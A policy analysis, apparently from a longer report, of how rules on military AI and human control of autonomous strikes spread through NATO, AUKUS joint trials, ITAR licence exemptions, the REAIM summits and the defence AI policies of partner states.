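Forces that want to connect their systems have a reason to change their rules even when no document requires it, because a state with an unusual rule receives less shared information, or receives it later. Johnson told the same conference that connecting allied command systems quickly would need streamlined assurance processes. In May 2026 NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, Paul Lynch, complained that differences in how allies regulate AI made it harder to combine their geospatial intelligence, according to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026).

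This pressure can make rules stricter or looser, and the state that owns the shared system has the most influence over the direction. Stanciuc reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), before the Ankara summit in July, that Washington has had a large say over allies' access to the strongest cyber-capable models. Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) warned that European allies' heavy dependence on American data-sharing infrastructure is risky, but judged a NATO-wide approach the only viable option for now.

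In spring 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, a command platform made by the American company Palantir, for the headquarters that runs its operations. NATO's communications agency said it took six months to go from stating the requirement to buying the system. When NATO bought it, the certification standard that might have applied was more than a year late.

The software brings together intelligence and helps staff find and manage targets. Suppose that an officer at NATO headquarters uses it to nominate a vehicle, and an ally's aircraft makes the strike. Constraints on that strike could come from several places:

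- Palantir decides what the officer sees on the screen, how many clicks an approval takes and what the software logs, and it built the product largely for American users.
- The company that supplies any AI model inside may attach terms of use, although the Pentagon has spent 2026 removing such terms from its own contracts.
- NATO's six principles apply because the buyer is a NATO body, and the project's leaders assess themselves against them.
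- The ally that owns the aircraft keeps its national rules on the use of force, and its pilot or commander can refuse the target.

The last of these is the firmest, because no software update can change it. But it applies only after the officer has accepted the software's suggestion, when the ally has perhaps a few minutes to decide. An ally that wanted an earlier constraint, such as a minimum set of evidence on screen before anyone could nominate a target, would have to get NATO to negotiate it with the supplier. The contract does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether NATO can refuse an update or inspect the logs itself. NSPM-11 protects American personnel against such changes but does not cover NATO staff.

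A common product could also spread good constraints much faster than a STANAG. If one update made the software record which evidence an officer had opened before approving a target, every headquarters using it would have the feature the same day, with no reservations. The next update could remove it just as quickly, so control over updates matters more than the settings at purchase.

Allies now have more products to choose from. In September, the French company Thales was in "quite advanced" talks with several NATO countries about its AI command software (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Thales in ‘quite advanced’ talks with NATO countries on AI-powered command software*). OpenAI has given NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped NATO operators build AI agents in a November exercise (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). Competition gives allies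 bargaining power over each supplier, but it may also bring several sets of built-in constraints onto one network.

### Three allies, three thresholds

*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a possible case in which three allies share one *kill chain*, the sequence of systems from detecting a target to destroying it. One ally requires a person to authorise each engagement. Another allows autonomous engagement within a pre-approved area. The third treats the same action as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. The network connects their machines but does not determine which rule applies.

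NATO allies differ on autonomous weapons. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely outside human control, while US Directive 3000.09 allows them after review. Oktenli also points out that it may be unclear after a strike who was responsible, because nobody has designated in advance whether it is the state whose platform fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold.

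A coalition commander can choose in advance which rule applies, but that choice does not bind a state that has not agreed to it. The commander may also have no time to choose during an engagement. Oktenli argues that people build fast targeting chains precisely to act before a commander can decide. NATO's targeting doctrine assumes a deliberate cycle with several decision points, and an autonomous engagement may be over before the first one is reached.

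Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form and that the shared system apply the strictest one by default. The system would log which threshold it applied, and allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises.

"Strictest" needs a definition, because thresholds do not always form a single scale. One ally might allow autonomous fire at any military target inside an area, and another only at equipment but anywhere. Neither rule is stricter overall. The safe reading is that the system may act alone only where every participant would let it. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the sets of strikes that each ally allows without further approval, the system may carry out on its own only the strikes in all three:

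P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃

In Oktenli's case, the first ally allows no autonomous strikes, so P₁ is empty and a person must approve every strike. If that ally left the chain, the system could act alone in self-defence inside the approved area, because the other two rules both allow it. Adding a state can only shrink the set of strikes the system may carry out alone or leave it unchanged.

The cost in speed depends on the attack. Suppose 12 drones approach a shared air-defence site and operators have 60 seconds to approve shots. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

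approvals possible = operators × seconds available ÷ seconds per approval

If one operator takes 10 seconds to approve each engagement, the site can engage six of the 12 drones, and the other six get through. At 20 seconds per approval, it can engage only three. Under either of the looser rules, it could engage all 12, provided they were inside the approved area.

More operators could make up the loss. Two operators taking 10 seconds per shot, or four taking 20 seconds, could approve all 12 shots if the software divided the targets between them. A coalition that can't find four trained operators for every site would have to accept some targets getting through or change the rule.

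A less demanding solution is to let one approval cover a group. The American directive lets an operator select a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and if the strict ally accepted something similar, a single decision could cover all 12 drones. The declaration would have to state whether the ally's doctrine allows this, so the machine-readable form needs a field for group size as well as one for human approval.

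The rule has other drawbacks. A state under attack may refuse to let a more cautious partner limit how it defends its own ship. Commanders may leave strict allies out of a chain to keep it fast, and would then lose those allies' radars. An enemy who learned the thresholds could size its drone attacks to exploit them.

Even so, the strictest threshold is the better default. Its main danger is a slow defence, which allies can foresee and plan around, for example by agreeing before an operation that each ship defends itself under its own country's rule. With the loosest threshold, a cautious ally may learn only afterwards that its sensors contributed to a strike its own law forbids. That ally would have good reason to disconnect from the network, which would harm the coalition far more than a delay of a few seconds.

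The proposal also fits NATO's procedure better than a common rule on human control would. Allies would only have to agree on a format for declaring their thresholds and on what the system does by default when declarations differ. STANAGs routinely cover shared data formats, and the interoperability requirement is easy to show here. NATO could set an effective date, as it does when all participants must implement a standard at the same time. Reservations would again be the weak point, since an ally that ratified the format but exempted itself from the default would leave the original problem in place.

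### Caution and speed across the Atlantic

A policy gap has opened between the United States and many of its European allies, which the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn described in a brief on 24 November (ICDS, 2026). Europeans had assumed that American policy would stay within the shared principles, and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would therefore comply with them. NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's new strategy invalidated the first assumption. According to the brief, Washington now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europe does not value speed for its own sake and wants AI that is safe, transparent and accountable.

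The urgent problem for a European ministry is that it can no longer treat American origin as evidence that a weapon meets NATO's standard. When the ministry bought an American weapon in 2024, the Pentagon used principles much like NATO's, but that may not be true when the ministry buys the replacement. NATO has no certificate for it to rely on instead.

There is a serious case for putting speed first, because a force that fields useful AI late may have to fight without it, at greater risk to its soldiers. Troops who use a system early also find its faults sooner than a committee would. The State Department has urged allies to adopt AI that Washington regards as trusted, and advocates of speed argue that common use of American products would give the alliance the interoperability that years of standards work has not. The certification standard supports their case, since almost three years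 after its deadline no ally can cite it.

The divide also doesn't fall neatly between America and Europe. NATO's review board has had instructions about speed since 2022, and the alliance sought faster adoption in its 2024 revision, while Joe Biden was still president. ICDS wants European allies to deploy military AI faster and to build an AI industry that does not depend on American models. Major General Dominique Luzeaux, a transformation leader at NATO, said in June that the alliance had already changed its approach to standards and experimentation (Peniston, 2026, *NATO has 'changed a lot' in four years, transformation leader says*).

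Part of the disagreement arises because "speed" is used for both how quickly a ministry buys AI and how quickly a weapon fires. A ministry can buy software in six months and still require a person to confirm each strike. Most arguments for faster adoption concern purchasing and updates, where the main risk is reduced testing. The argument for removing the person applies to fewer situations, mainly defence against many fast weapons at once, where even the cautious ally might accept an exception.

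### Admiral Vandier and classified information

Shared testing and declared thresholds both require allies to exchange classified information. In late November 2026, Russian media reported that Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for transforming the alliance's forces, had said that outdated security policies limit such exchanges and so hold back NATO's use of AI.

Neither Sputnik nor ПРАЙМ, a Russian business news agency, quotes Vandier directly. Both credit a publication called *Rapporteur*, which is probably the Brussels newsletter from the news site Euractiv. ПРАЙМ's *СМИ* (2026) puts one sentence in quotation marks but attributes it to *Rapporteur*. Both outlets belong to the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya, which has an interest in making NATO look dysfunctional, so their reports amount to one.

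The remark is nevertheless plausible, because a commander trying to put allied data on a common network has good reason to complain about classification rules. On 25 November, the day before the Russian reports, Vandier presented a "combat cloud" project to all 32 allies, according to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026). The French newsletter said that the project draws on lessons from Ukraine, is due to operate next year and will involve industry heavily. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) had already described a very high compliance burden and little agreement across the alliance on what counts as a "sovereign" cloud.

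NATO can release documents when it decides to. The EU's security research institute, EUISS (2026), reports that Secretary General Mark Rutte gave a set of standardization agreements to the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service soon after taking office. Test records are harder to release than standards because they can expose a system's weaknesses.

Classification rules therefore limit what any NATO certificate could establish. An ally could show that it followed the agreed process without revealing any results, and others could accept its word. But to rely on the drone's 299 clean returns, other allies would need to see the records or send their own people to watch the flights.

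## What the AUKUS partners exchange in joint AI trials

Since April 2023, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have sent engineers and troops to each other's trials, where they have trained AI models together, flown them on one another's drones and attacked one another's robots to see what fails. Officials have published many details of the systems involved but almost nothing about how well they worked.

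### The trials from 2023 to 2026

The first trial took place at Upavon in Wiltshire, England, in April 2023. A swarm of drones had to detect and track military vehicles in real time. According to Seapower's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*, which reprints the British release, more than 70 military personnel, civilian officials and contractors took part, and the drones included the British Blue Bear Ghost and the Australian CT220. The ground vehicles included a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle and an OT-90, a troop carrier from the former Eastern Bloc.

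Engineers exchanged models between the three nations and retrained them to recognise new targets while the drones were in the air. According to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, this was the first time that AI developed jointly by the three had flown on coalition drones for a reconnaissance mission. None of the three governments published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how well the retrained models worked, or whether learning the new targets made them worse at recognising the old ones.

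The next trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE), took place in South Australia in late 2023. Australian scientists used electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation against British and American robotic ground vehicles while the vehicles carried out missions. Some vehicles stood in for missile launchers, but none carried weapons. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024), the trial tested whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to their network.

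TORVICE was usefully designed because the attackers came from a country that had not supplied the vehicles and gained nothing from a flattering result. Jamming is also when a lost-link routine matters most. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* reports "a large number of missions", including route reconnaissance, but does not give the number completed or describe what the vehicles did when they lost contact.

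In February and March 2024, by the dates in Janes, the partners moved to Project Convergence, a multinational experiment hosted by the US Army. Several drones from each country shared the same airspace while a joint team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* describes one sequence in some detail:

1. A British RedKite drone, working with a plug-in for a shared map application, found the positions of the opposing force.
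2. A second drone took detailed images to confirm them.
3. The information went to an operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" provided human oversight.
4. An Australian XT-8 drone then made a simulated strike.

In this trial, an officer decided whether one country's weapon would strike targets detected by another country's sensor, which makes it the clearest public example of an oversight constraint working across borders. Several facts that would show how well the constraint worked are missing, including the officer's nationality, what was on the screen, how long each decision took and whether the officer ever refused a strike. Refusing is also easier when the strike is simulated and nobody is shooting back.

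The 2025 activities centred on Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia. A military headquarters directed AI-equipped air, land and sea platforms to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay, again with simulated strikes, according to the Australian Department of Defence. During the same exercise, AI models aboard an Australian P-8A Poseidon, a crewed submarine-hunting aircraft, sorted data from the three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating sonar sensors dropped from aircraft.

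Wing Commander Kate Conroy, the Responsible AI Lead from Jericho Disruptive Innovation, an Australian defence innovation group, said the crew were always in control and that "AI is a helper, not a decider", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). Officials also said the models let crews find submarines faster than operators could alone, but published no times. In March 2025, the team had tested new versions of the algorithms against each other at Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. That is a sound way to choose between models. The scores were not made public, but all three countries presumably saw them.

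The work continued in March 2026 with an experiment on Salisbury Plain, where a shared command hub let the partners exchange mission and sensor data in near real time.

### The ten-hour figure

Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said it was a huge milestone to collect data, train AI systems, test them and adapt to unexpected threats "in less than 10-hours at the edge", meaning close to the fighting instead of in a distant data centre. Fox News carried the same quotation, so its report does not independently confirm the figure.

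Sablon's previous sentence was about the partnership's goal, so it is slightly unclear whether a team had completed the whole cycle in that time or only expected to. There is no public breakdown of the hours, and no published score for a model produced this way.

For anyone who has to trust the result, the time for testing matters most. As explained earlier, showing 99% reliability takes 299 failure-free, independent runs. Fitting that many live runs into ten hours would mean finishing one every two minutes, with no time left to collect data or train anything. A target recogniser is easier to test because it can score thousands of stored images in minutes. But those images have to show the new target in varied conditions, and 300 frames from one pass over one vehicle give very few independent results. Ten hours is plausible for a quick update and a check for obvious faults, but too short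 to gather the evidence a careful ministry would want before a strike.

Getting a model into a national force takes far longer. According to iTnews' *AUKUS partners to expand AI in submarine tracking*, the three defence ministers said in December 2023 that their forces had demonstrated AI for sonobuoy data on aircraft such as the P-8A. The first flight on an Australian P-8A came about 19 months later.

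### What has to cross the border to swap a model

Sablon said that each nation used to train its own models on its own data for its own platforms, and that the partners could now use any combination of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. Suppose Australia wants to run a British vehicle recogniser on one of its drones. For the swap to work, the two countries have to share several things:

1. They share data. A model trained on images from a British camera at one height may do badly on images from an Australian camera at another, so the developers need samples from both. Sablon counted this as a benefit of the coalition, which no longer relied on American operational data alone, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024).
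2. They agree on labels. The Warrior and the OT-90 at Upavon are both tracked vehicles that carry infantry. If Britain labels them both "troop carrier" and Australia has separate labels for friendly and enemy types, the British model cannot give the Australian operator the distinction that matters most.
3. They match the software interfaces. The drone has to supply images in the size and format the model expects. Its display has to read the model's output, which is usually a box around the target, a label and a confidence score. The model also has to fit the drone's onboard computer.
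4. They settle who holds the test set. Australia needs images that the British developers have never seen, taken with its own cameras.
5. They get permission. Officials have to clear the data and the model for release to the other country. If either contains American technology, US export rules apply even when no American takes part in the exchange.

None of this transfers the constraint on firing. A recogniser produces a label and a score, while the rule that a person must confirm the target is set in the receiving drone's software, its ground station and its crew's orders. Australia could therefore install a British model correctly and still use it under different rules from Britain's. The rules could also differ less visibly, in the confidence score a detection needs before crews see it. If British crews see only detections above 90% and Australian crews see everything above 60%, the Australians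 will have to judge many more doubtful targets from the same model.

To exchange the limits as well, the partners would have to attach them to the model. A model card could list the cameras, heights and target types covered in testing, along with the confidence threshold and approval step the testers assumed. The AUKUS teams may already do this, but they have not published a card.

### What the 2024 licence exemption changed

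American military technology, including software and technical data, falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An exporter normally needs a State Department licence to send a controlled item abroad, and the recipient needs further approval to pass it on. This system suits the sale of a few missiles much better than the exchange of AI models that change every week.

Since 1 September 2024, an exemption in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) has let approved parties in the three AUKUS countries exchange most defence items without a licence. American companies must register with the department, British and Australian ones must become "authorised users", and the exchange must take place within the three countries' territory. The exemption also limits the value of a transfer and the manufacture of major weapons abroad.

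The August rule differs from the draft in two ways that matter for AI. It drops an exclusion specific to source code, and it no longer excludes drones' flight-control and vehicle-management systems, which the draft excluded because of an international agreement to limit the spread of missiles. The exemption also allows transfers of classified items, subject to each country's security rules.

Companies have taken up the exemption. It had more than 700 authorised users in Australia and Britain by December 2025, according to the final version of the rule, the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The final version also added a separate exemption for some transfers that support the partners' forces outside their own territory, which should help aircraft and ships operating far from home.

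The main remaining obstacle is the Excluded Technology List, which covers items that still need a licence. The final rule left it unchanged (DLA Piper, 2026). The department compared three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia with the list and estimated that about 18% would be ineligible for the exemption. Those requests took an average of 16.6 days to process, which is quick for arms exports, but a team that retrained a model every ten hours could produce about 40 versions in that time. Partners working on an excluded item would want a licence for a series of versions, with limits on how far a new one may differ from the last.

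The list also affects the partners' main current project, on payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, because it excludes design methods and manufacturing know-how for some parts used only in classified payloads. One company or group told the department that this entry would disrupt AUKUS work, but officials kept it to protect critical technologies. In September 2026 the department issued an interim rule that narrows its controls on certain uncrewed underwater vehicles from 19 October, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Each partner keeps its own excluded list, and the department says the three will never match perfectly.

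The partners also need a shared place to store the data they have permission to export. According to The Strategist, an Australian security policy site, the separate classified clouds the three countries are building will improve sharing within each country but fall short of what AUKUS needs. The Pentagon asked for US$5 million in 2023 for a shared AUKUS AI hub to support data transfers and joint simulation, according to the United States Studies Centre. It is unclear whether the hub came into use.

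### "Safe and responsible" without a pass mark

Every official account of the trials includes some assurance about safe use. Checking it requires the test method and an acceptance criterion, the score a system must reach to be cleared for use. None of the four main trials has a published acceptance criterion.

| Trial | Official wording | What officials published about method | What would let others judge the result |
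|---|---|---|---|
| Upavon, 2023 | "shared values of safe and responsible AI" | Joint "test and evaluation processes", without a description | Detection and false-alarm rates before and after retraining |
| TORVICE, 2023 | "values of safe and responsible use of AI" | The types of attack | Share of missions completed, and behaviour after losing contact |
| Project Convergence, 2024 | "context-appropriate meaningful human control" | An officer's place in the sequence before a simulated strike | Time per decision, and number of refusals |
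| P-8A flights, 2025 | "AI is a helper, not a decider" | A comparison of algorithm versions | Submarines found with and without the AI |

The three AUKUS governments flew their drones together but have not agreed on common wording about who controls them. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* refers to meaningful human control and applies the phrase to all of AUKUS. The Australian account of the same trial refers only to safe and responsible use. American policy uses neither phrase for weapons. Directive 3000.09 instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

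The assurances have also become rarer. The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (May 2026) lists strike among the purposes of the undersea payloads and does not mention responsible AI or human control. One short fact sheet is weak evidence of a change in policy. But the Pentagon had dropped its "responsible AI" principles four months earlier, and a British official who wanted the phrase back in a joint text might now have to argue for it.

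### The state of Pillar II and its missing standard

David Nockels, who runs the Australian side of Pillar II, gave an unusually full account of it in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar*, an industry briefing in mid-2026. He rejected the common criticism that Pillar II has delivered nothing, and said much of the work is classified. The publicly known work includes the P-8A flights, the Shoalwater Bay models, and controlling *Excalibur*, a British undersea vehicle, from a centre in Australia while the vehicle was in British waters. In late 2025 the partners tried out about 30 industry products off Australia's east coast.

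The undersea project now has priority. In its first phase, with deliveries due from 2027, each country will develop payloads with a different kind of effect, which the other two will be able to buy and fit to their own vehicles. Joint development will come later. The partners were still deciding on the list of payloads when Nockels spoke.

Nockels described licence-free trade as a success, with about 620 Australian organisations registered, nearly 2,500 notices of planned transfers and more than $460 million in exports from Australia. The excluded list remained a barrier, and Australia was lobbying Congress to ease it through the 2027 defence bill. Companies had consistently named cyber security among the most pressing problems, because each country accredits their systems separately. Officials hoped to have practical proposals for the three governments by the end of 2026.

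Interchangeable payloads make common testing more urgent. If an Australian vehicle carries an American sensor payload whose AI identifies submarines by sound, the Australian navy needs to know how often that AI is wrong in Australian waters. The British fact sheet promises "shared standards" and common control systems, which may cover plugs, data formats and commands but not evidence of reliability.

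No common AUKUS assurance standard for AI is public, though officials have claimed progress towards one. Sablon described an interchangeable process for data, models and platforms, and the United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* credits the governments with work to align certification settings. But Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* that the three countries take different approaches to software assurance and certification for autonomous systems. Mako also warns that developers may update AI components faster than testers can validate them. The article proposes aligned standards, common rules on data and an Australian doctrine on human control.

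Both accounts can be true, because engineers can make models interchangeable long before their certifiers agree on what counts as a pass. A classified standard could also exist, but the companies building payloads would need at least part of it, and Nockels did not mention one to an audience full of those companies.

### Three close partners or a closed club

One reason for optimism about AUKUS is that it has only three members. Mutual recognition requires a separate decision in each direction, since Australia can accept American tests without the United States accepting Australian ones. Among n countries, that means n × (n − 1) decisions, or 6 for AUKUS and 992 for NATO's 32 members. A common standard would reduce the work for NATO, but its members would first have to agree on one.

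The three partners have also shared intelligence for decades. Britain and the United States formed an intelligence partnership in 1946, and Australia joined what became the Five Eyes group, according to the US Army's *Common Knowledge*. British and American military laboratories had been developing AI together since December 2020, according to ITPro's *UK and US defence labs collaborate on mission-ready AI tech*. The partners' engineers have now watched the same flights, so they can debate a result without first having to establish that it happened.

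Even so, more than three years after Upavon, there is no public case of one partner clearing an AI system for service because of another's tests. The American armed services do not automatically accept each other's test results either, although they belong to the same government. Political commitment may also weaken. A cross-party committee of British MPs warned in April 2026 that "political drift" could derail AUKUS (Scott, 2026, *UK defence committee warns on AUKUS commitment, calls for renewed impetus*).

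It is unclear whether anything the three partners agree on could reach a fourth country. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will* calls AUKUS a "layered club" that favours those who set the standards, own the networks and accredit the users. US export rules fit that description. The State Department declined companies' request for an open licence covering NATO and Five Eyes partners, and it also declined to add Canada to the AUKUS exemption. An item sent to Britain under the exemption still needs American approval before it goes to a third country.

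Japan, which is not an AUKUS member, joined AUKUS tests of communication with autonomous underwater vehicles at Talisman Sabre in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Communicating with a vehicle requires a shared signal format, but it does not require Japan to see anyone's training data or test scores.

AUKUS is therefore better placed than NATO to share evidence among its members but worse placed to pass it to outsiders. The 2027 deliveries will test how well the members share evidence. If Australia puts an American payload into service using American test records and a few of its own runs in local waters, the partners will have achieved mutual recognition in practice. If each navy repeats the full set of trials, they will be able to exchange payloads without being able to rely on each other's evidence.

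Countries outside AUKUS would find the trial method useful even without the secret details. It would include the labelling scheme, the list of attacks a vehicle must survive, the number of runs and the pass mark. The partners could start with TORVICE, because jamming, lasers and false navigation signals threaten every country's robots. They could publish how to run such a trial without revealing how their own vehicles performed.

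## How far the norms have spread beyond the two alliances

Most states belong to neither NATO nor AUKUS. They encounter American and allied limits on military AI through a Pentagon forum for defence ministries, a State Department declaration, a series of summits, arms contracts and the conditions on European research funding. These channels have spread the wording of the limits to dozens of countries and the procedures to a few. No state is publicly known to have used any of them to obtain another state's test results.

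### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon's AI office founded the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020 so that friendly defense ministries could compare practices. The 16 members, which take on no duties by joining, are Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

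The tenth meeting, in October 2024, was about putting responsible AI into practice. Members met in person for the first time and worked through tabletop exercises in a confidential setting, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024). Officials who rehearse a review this way can copy its steps at home, but because the setting was confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any have.

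By June 2025 the forum's subject had changed to AI use cases, including prototypes and autonomy on missions (CDAO, 2025). This one change proves little, since a forum can alternate between topics. There appears to be no public record of a later meeting.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Forty-seven states had endorsed it by that November (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). The U.S. State Department's list (2023) includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore. TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* counted India, China, Russia, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the absentees.

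The Declaration is not legally binding. Its measures include rigorous testing, operator training and senior oversight of the riskiest uses. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes another measure, that states should make their AI "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". An endorser can meet that measure without showing anything to another state.

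Some of the wording comes from the Pentagon, whose 2020 principle of governability calls for the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". NATO's 2021 principle and the Declaration use the same phrase. The February 2023 version of the Declaration also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version omits this.

In March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries met at a State Department plenary to plan three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. By then 54 states had endorsed the text, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The groups could have turned the text into common procedures, such as an audit checklist. The process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit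 on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside governments, and each summit has produced a non-binding document. The counts below come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) by RSIS, a Singapore research school, and from the list of endorsers in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

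| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 within three weeks, 45 by July | No | No |

China rejected the Seoul text mainly because of its language on keeping people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Just Security.

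The newest text, REAIM (2026), is the most practical. It recommends that states test AI in proportion to its risks and tie each system to the uses for which testers have validated it, which is close to an operating envelope. It also recommends that states keep audit trails, set up incident reporting and consider naming a chief responsible AI officer. AI that helps commanders decide should "support, not replace" human judgement. It warns that advances, up to and including artificial general intelligence, may outpace assurance methods.

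The text is weaker on exchanges between states. Governments may share their policies and their methods for legal review, and may explore visits to one another's facilities, but only voluntarily and where national security allows. The text has no provision for sharing test results. RSIS notes that it also omits three of the five core recommendations of the expert commission that advised the process, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

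Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports two explanations from people involved. Some governments hesitated because they were unsure where US-European relations were heading. Others, according to Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The American withdrawal and the more concrete text came at the same summit, so we cannot tell from the fall in signatures which mattered more.

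Twenty of the 45 endorsers on the Spanish list belong to neither NATO nor AUKUS, among them Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Chile. The list also includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia are missing from it, though all five endorsed the American Declaration in 2023. They rely on American protection, so they may have been reluctant to sign without Washington, but slow paperwork could also explain their absence.

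### Arms sales

Some constraints come with a weapon regardless of what the buyer has signed. India has endorsed neither the Declaration nor any REAIM text, but in October 2024 it agreed to buy 31 MQ-9B drones from the United States. Indian crews will work at the manufacturer's ground stations, so they are likely to learn much of the American procedure for releasing a weapon.

Washington also monitors some weapons after delivery. Its inspectors check that the buyer still has the equipment, stores it securely and uses it for authorised purposes. A crew that routinely confirmed strikes without looking at the target could pass such an inspection.

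Since 2025 the administration has also promoted American AI itself as an export. According to Grantland and colleagues, its AI Action Plan aims to get allies to use American AI and adopt US export controls. A country that uses American AI will also import whatever limits the product has.

### The European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund funds joint military research and development by companies in the EU and Norway, and had a budget of nearly €8 billion when it began in 2021. Its founding regulation bars it from funding lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility of meaningful human control" over choosing and engaging targets in strikes against people.

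Unlike the other channels, this one penalizes violations by making projects that break the rule ineligible for funding. Applicants assess the ethics of their own projects, and the European Commission screens the proposals. The screening comes close to an outside check, but it is done on paper, years before a crew uses the weapon.

The bar is also narrow. A government can build the same weapon with its own money, and research on countermeasures remains eligible. It is unclear whether a drone that autonomously finds and attacks tanks would count as striking people, since tanks have crews. The fund's budget runs to the end of 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed moving defence research into a larger competitiveness fund from 2028, so negotiators will have to restate the bar or let it lapse.

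### Four partner policies

**Japan** has the most detailed rules of the four. The defence ministry issued a basic policy on AI in July 2024 and guidelines for research and development of AI-enabled equipment in June 2025. Officials sort projects by risk, and a high-risk one needs a legal and policy review as well as a technical review. Like the United States, Japan reviews projects before development. But a lethal weapon that operates with no human involvement cannot pass the Japanese review, whereas Directive 3000.09 allows the United States to approve one.

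**South Korea** has published much less about how its defence ministry reviews AI. Its clearest commitments are in the international texts it has endorsed or sponsored, including the Blueprint for Action from the summit it hosted. Its general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used solely for national defence or security.

Singapore announced four principles for defence AI in 2021: responsible, reliable, robust and safe. The Pentagon had adopted its principles a year earlier, and NATO adopted its own the same year. The first two words are also on the Pentagon's list, but Singapore has no separate principle for bias or for the ability to switch a system off.

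In October 2024, India launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework is meant to guide developers and evaluators, so it is closer in purpose to the American toolkit than to a rule on the use of force.

| Partner | Overlap with earlier US or NATO texts | Main difference | Highest level of transfer visible in public |
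|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Review before development, sorted by risk | Excludes fully autonomous lethal weapons | Shared procedure, in part |
| South Korea | Endorsed the US Declaration | Little published national procedure | Shared wording |
| Singapore | "Responsible" and "reliable" | No separate principle on bias or switching off | Shared wording |
| India | Reliability, transparency and fairness | Adds privacy; outside the Declaration and REAIM | Loosely shared wording, plus procedure that comes with American equipment |

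Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to the AI Partnership for Defense, so they may have received more in private than the table shows.

### Three reasons for similar texts

Two ministries can publish similar AI principles because one copied the other, because both drew on the same civilian source, or because one hopes to sell to the other or fight beside it. Words such as "reliable" appear in nearly every list, so overlap alone does not show which explanation is correct.

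Copied texts keep unusual phrases from the original, so the five words on unintended consequences are good evidence that NATO and the Declaration's drafters worked from the Pentagon's text. The order of publication is also evidence, since a copy cannot appear before the original. Drafting files, or interviews with the officials who wrote the text, would be stronger evidence than either.

India's and Singapore's lists probably owe more to civilian AI policy than to the Pentagon. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in May 2019, nine months before the Pentagon adopted its own. The OECD principles cover privacy, which is in India's list but in neither the Pentagon's five principles nor NATO's six. They also describe good AI as "robust, secure and safe", and Singapore's list uses "robust" and "safe" too. However, officials in either country could have read all of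 these texts.

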